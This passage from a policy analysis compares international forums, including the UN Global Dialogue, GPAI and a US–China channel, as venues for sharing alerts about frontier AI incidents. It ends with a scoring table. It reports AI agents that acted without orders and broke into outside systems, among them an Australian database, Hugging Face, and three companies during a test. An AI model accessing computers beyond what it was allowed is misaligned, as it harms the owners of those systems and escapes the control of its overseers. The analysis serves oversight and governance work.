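GPAI's members normally meet twice a year but can decide some matters in writing. OECD staff could also have asked OpenAI for more information under the company reporting framework. If OpenAI had ignored the request, the worst penalty would have been removal from a list. The AI summits had no staff to make even that request. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founders signed their agreement the same month, could at most have passed public information to its members.

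The channel between the United States and China would have been the most useful forum that week, but it did not yet exist. American officials could have used it to tell Chinese officials that the agents were acting without orders and what to look for in Chinese laboratories, but they could have passed on only what OpenAI had told them. An alert system between governments depends on each government finding out in time, which requires a domestic duty to report that the United States does not clearly have.

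### The United States, China and everyone else

The United States and China would have the most to learn from each other's incidents. A warning that a training method makes agents behave dangerously is most valuable to the laboratories likely to use that method, and many of those are in the other country.

If a forum requires both the United States and China to attend, either can end it by leaving. The two rivals may also say so little that their presence achieves nothing. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from the American laboratory Sandia, describes the results of earlier official talks as modest and attributes this to commercial and strategic competition and to disagreement over values and the role of the UN. The network of government testing institutes has avoided these problems by working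 without China, but that approach makes little sense for sharing warnings about accidents.

A forum with both powers also needs a rule for admitting others. It could base membership on capability and give a seat to any country that is home to a developer close to the frontier. Experts could update the list each year, and members, unlike those of the OECD, would not have to judge whether an applicant shared their values. But the rule would reward governments for entering the AI race, and it would exclude countries without such a developer, including Australia.

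Exposure to risk would be a fairer criterion but a poor way to limit numbers, since almost every country has computer systems that an AI agent could enter. The two criteria work better together. A forum could use capability to assign permanent seats and exposure to choose who joins the discussion of a particular incident. Similarly, Article 31 of the UN Charter lets a state outside the Security Council join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that state's interests specially affected. Under such a rule, if someone had told Australia about the breach of its database, it would have had a place in any talks about it.

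Countries that no incident has touched yet would still have no say, which is the most direct conflict between keeping the forum small and giving more countries a voice. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that narrow agreements and coalitions of like-minded states might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes. In practice, the smaller group could report to the Global Dialogue each year and be required to answer written questions from any UN member. Critics could fairly say that other countries would hear about decisions only afterwards, without helping to make them. But officials are unlikely to describe a weakness in a frontier model to 193 delegations, so delegates to a forum that included every country would probably hear little of importance.

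### What to discuss, and who can stop it

A narrow mandate keeps other topics from crowding out frontier risk, as jobs, culture and investment did when later summits added them to the agenda. But a forum with such a mandate would struggle to win most governments' support if it offered them neither skills nor computing power. A forum with few permanent members can do without that support at first, but a universal one can't.

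Even a narrow mandate can favor one explanation of an incident over another. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Scientific Panel presented the July incident mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They see a failure of corporate oversight and worry that the panel's account makes a company's misconduct look like a technical problem. The criticism is partly fair. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it treats agents adopting their own goals as the graver concern. A forum could avoid taking sides by defining its subject as a type of event, such as an AI system accessing outside computers without permission,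 and leaving the cause open.

The definition also needs a sensible threshold. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* says that other laboratories have reported similar behaviour since July, and cites one account that puts the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. Officials would soon stop reading the reports if developers had to file one for every incident, but a threshold limited to deaths would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face.

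A forum could discuss subjects other than incidents. In an opinion article for Caixin in November 2026, Gilad Abiri argued that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would do more to prevent harm than an alert sent after something had gone wrong, but they would also be much harder to agree on, because a duty to test for longer could make one country lose its lead. Starting with incidents seems wiser, and the incident reports might later help justify stricter testing.

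A forum needs agreement to adopt a common text, but not to start a discussion. A quarter of the members, for example, could put an incident on the agenda, while joint statements could still require consensus. A major power might walk out rather than discuss its own companies' failures, but there is some evidence against this. The United States took part in the Security Council's September meeting even though it disliked the subject and could not veto the meeting.

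Such a rule cannot work with only two members, since either can stop the discussion by staying silent. A forum of perhaps eight or ten states would still be small enough for confidential talks, and its other members could keep a subject on the agenda when the United States or China wanted to drop it.

### Secrecy and legitimacy

Companies and governments have good reasons not to publish everything about an incident, because the details may help criminals repeat it, reveal trade secrets or expose a weakness to a rival. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI requested secure channels that would link governments with operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts, Xinhua reported.

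But officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell when they are doing so. Tucker and colleagues complain of "structural opacity" in the Scientific Panel, even though it publishes its reports. A closed group of powerful states and companies would face far stronger complaints.

A time limit would reduce this conflict. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix it before they publish. A frontier-risk forum could immediately share details with its members and warn affected states in general terms, then publish a summary within 90 days unless an independent expert agreed to a delay. That deadline would be manageable, since OpenAI published a long technical report 36 days after its first disclosure.

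Secrecy also makes it harder to verify what participants say. A Chinese official who hears that an American model has escaped may suspect a trick, and an American official who hears that a Chinese developer has solved the problem may want proof. At the same Council meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common tests and ways of verifying commitments, which would help in both cases. The 2026 study of hardware-level governance found that the tools for monitoring how developers use their chips are not ready. Simpler checks are available now. Each government could run an agreed test on the other country's released models, and an evaluator could confirm a developer's account without publishing its secrets. METR's investigation of the July incident is a useful precedent, but METR had OpenAI's permission. Washington and Beijing would each have to trust the evaluator, or use their own and exchange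 the results.

### Getting answers from developers

Developers usually know about an incident before any government does, and they decide how much to reveal. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, observes that developers retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. For example, according to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment.

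A forum can invite companies to speak, as the Security Council did, and their engineers may well be the only people who can explain an incident. But an invited company can decline to answer. An American state can demand more information from OpenAI than the UN can, because its attorney general can issue subpoenas. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October. Alabama's attorney general had sent one in August.

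The most reliable arrangement would be for national authorities to collect the facts under domestic law and take them to the forum. But governments may leave out facts that embarrass their leading companies, and employees may be less candid if their answers could be used in court. To encourage candor, aviation regulators often don't punish people who voluntarily report safety problems. The same protection would encourage reporting in AI, though it would be hard to justify for a company that had ignored earlier warnings.

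Voluntary commitments may fill part of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The audits could give American officials something concrete to share with other governments. None of the six companies is Chinese, and any of them could later lose interest in the accord.

Companies should probably not be present when governments decide how to act on the evidence companies have provided, because governments that relied on them for both facts and advice would have trouble noticing when the advice was self-serving.

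### Speed, staff and money

New laws in New York and Illinois will cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours from the start of 2027. An international alert should be at least as fast, because software can spread across borders within minutes. But early reports are often wrong, and a false alarm between rivals could do harm. OpenAI understandably wanted to finish its internal investigation before telling Australia, but later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Members could avoid this dilemma by sending a short, provisional alert within hours and a fuller account some weeks later.

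The line for AI incidents should also connect with the one for military crises. An AI agent breaking into a foreign network can look exactly like a state attack. The United States and China agreed at their September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press. If the officials who receive an AI alert cannot quickly reach military commanders, the warning may arrive too late to prevent a mistake.

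Someone also has to read the alerts and notice what they have in common. The Scientific Panel points out that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is the strongest reason to have an expert secretariat. But its staff would hold unusually sensitive records of AI failures, and both major powers would worry about spies. Both might accept a small team in a third country that kept summaries and left the technical files with national authorities. The analysis would be less thorough, but a leak would do less damage.

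A team like this would cost little by the AI industry's standards, even at the several million dollars a year that Wyckoff estimates for a new international body. Fixed contributions from member governments would be safer than donations, which can stop when a donor is displeased, and much safer than money from the companies under discussion. Because guaranteed funding can keep a useless body running, members should review its work before they renew its funding.

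### What Track 2 talks can contribute

Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings of experts from different countries who have no government authority to negotiate. In Track 1.5 talks, some officials join them. Both kinds can continue when official relations are bad, and participants can try out ideas that diplomats could not safely propose.

Camp and Bachman recommend adding more scientists and other technical experts to these talks, so that participants can identify technical problems and work out solutions. They also want US national laboratories to help run the talks. Their affiliation with Sandia, one of those laboratories, gives them an interest in the idea. But the argument is sound, because foreign policy specialists can agree that losing control of AI would be bad without being able to say what a laboratory should measure.

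Scientists have already agreed on more specific language than their governments. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who include leading Western and Chinese researchers, agreed in a March 2024 statement from Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A regulator could turn that into a test more easily than the "minimum guardrails" that government leaders later promised.

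Neither government had to follow the Beijing statement, however. The basic weakness of Track 2 is that its participants can't commit a state or a company. They also may not know the secrets that matter most, and a government can use a busy programme of unofficial meetings as an excuse to avoid official ones.

The route from unofficial to official talks can be short. The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations runs Track 2 dialogues (see its website and videos such as NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the committee's anniversary dinner in November 2026 to describe what he wanted from the official AI dialogue, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The experts in the unofficial talks could sensibly draft what the official channel still lacks: a definition of a serious incident, a one-page alert form and a few invented cases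 for both sides to practise on. Officials could then adopt or reject a finished text.

### How the existing forums compare

The table scores six forums as they stood in early December 2026. A score of 2 means a forum largely has the feature, 1 means it partly has it, and 0 means it has little or none of it. A question mark means published accounts do not settle how far the forum has the feature. The scores are judgements. Adding them up would be misleading because secure funding, for example, does not make up for the absence of an important government.

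| Feature | Global Dialogue | Security Council | GPAI | AI summits | WAICO | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese participation | 1: both may attend, but the US sent only a working-level official | 2: both have permanent seats | 0: China is not a member | 2: both endorsed the latest declaration | 0: the US is not a member | 2: it consists of these two |
| Admission by capability or exposure | 1: every exposed state is in, but capability counts for nothing | 1: seats are unrelated to AI, but affected states can join a discussion | 0: applicants need the OECD principles and every member's consent | 0: each host picks its guests | 0: founders joined by signing, whatever their capability | 1: it includes the most capable states and no other exposed ones |
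| Narrow mandate | 0: seven themes share two days | 1: it can give frontier risk a meeting, among many other crises | 0: it covers AI policy in general | 1: Bletchley was narrow, but later summits were not | 0: training and innovation come first | 1: the channel is for incidents, but the talks also cover benefits |
| No single state can stop discussion | 2: a resolution fixes the yearly meeting | 2: nine votes are enough to meet | 0: members decide by consensus | 1: guests cannot block a subject, but the host can drop it | ?: accounts of the launch give no voting rule | 0: either side can end the talks |
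| Protection of secrets | 0: it meets in public | 1: it can meet in private but has no system for company secrets | 0: the OECD publishes companies' answers | 1: some hosts hold small closed sessions | ?: no known rules | 1: talks are private, but the rules for handling secrets are unknown |
| Access to developers | 1: companies may speak but need not answer questions | 1: three American companies briefed it, but no Chinese one did | 1: several leading American developers report, but no Chinese ones | 2: developers from both countries made pledges in Seoul | ?: developers' role is unclear | 1: each government can ask its own companies, but US reporting duties are weak |
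| Expert secretariat | 1: it can use the Scientific Panel's work but has few staff | 0: it relies on invited experts | 2: it has OECD staff and national expert centres | 1: a scientific report grew out of Bletchley, but the summits have no staff | 1: it plans a headquarters in Shanghai | 0: neither side has said who will staff the channel |
| Secure funding | 0: it depends on existing UN resources and donations | 1: the UN budget pays for it but is short of cash | 2: the OECD budget and members' fees pay for it | 1: each host pays for one summit | 1: China has pledged training, but the shared budget is unclear | 2: it costs two large governments very little |
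| Speed | 0: it meets once a year | 1: it can meet within days but took nine weeks in 2026 | 0: it normally meets twice a year | 0: the next summit is in 2027 | 0: it is still setting up | 1: prompt alerts are the aim, but nobody has shown that the channel works |
| A voice for other states | 2: every UN member can take part | 1: ten elected members have a vote, and others need an invitation | 1: it has 46 member countries, but only one in Africa | 1: many states attend, if the host invites them | 1: it has 29 founders, including many developing countries | 0: no other state takes part |
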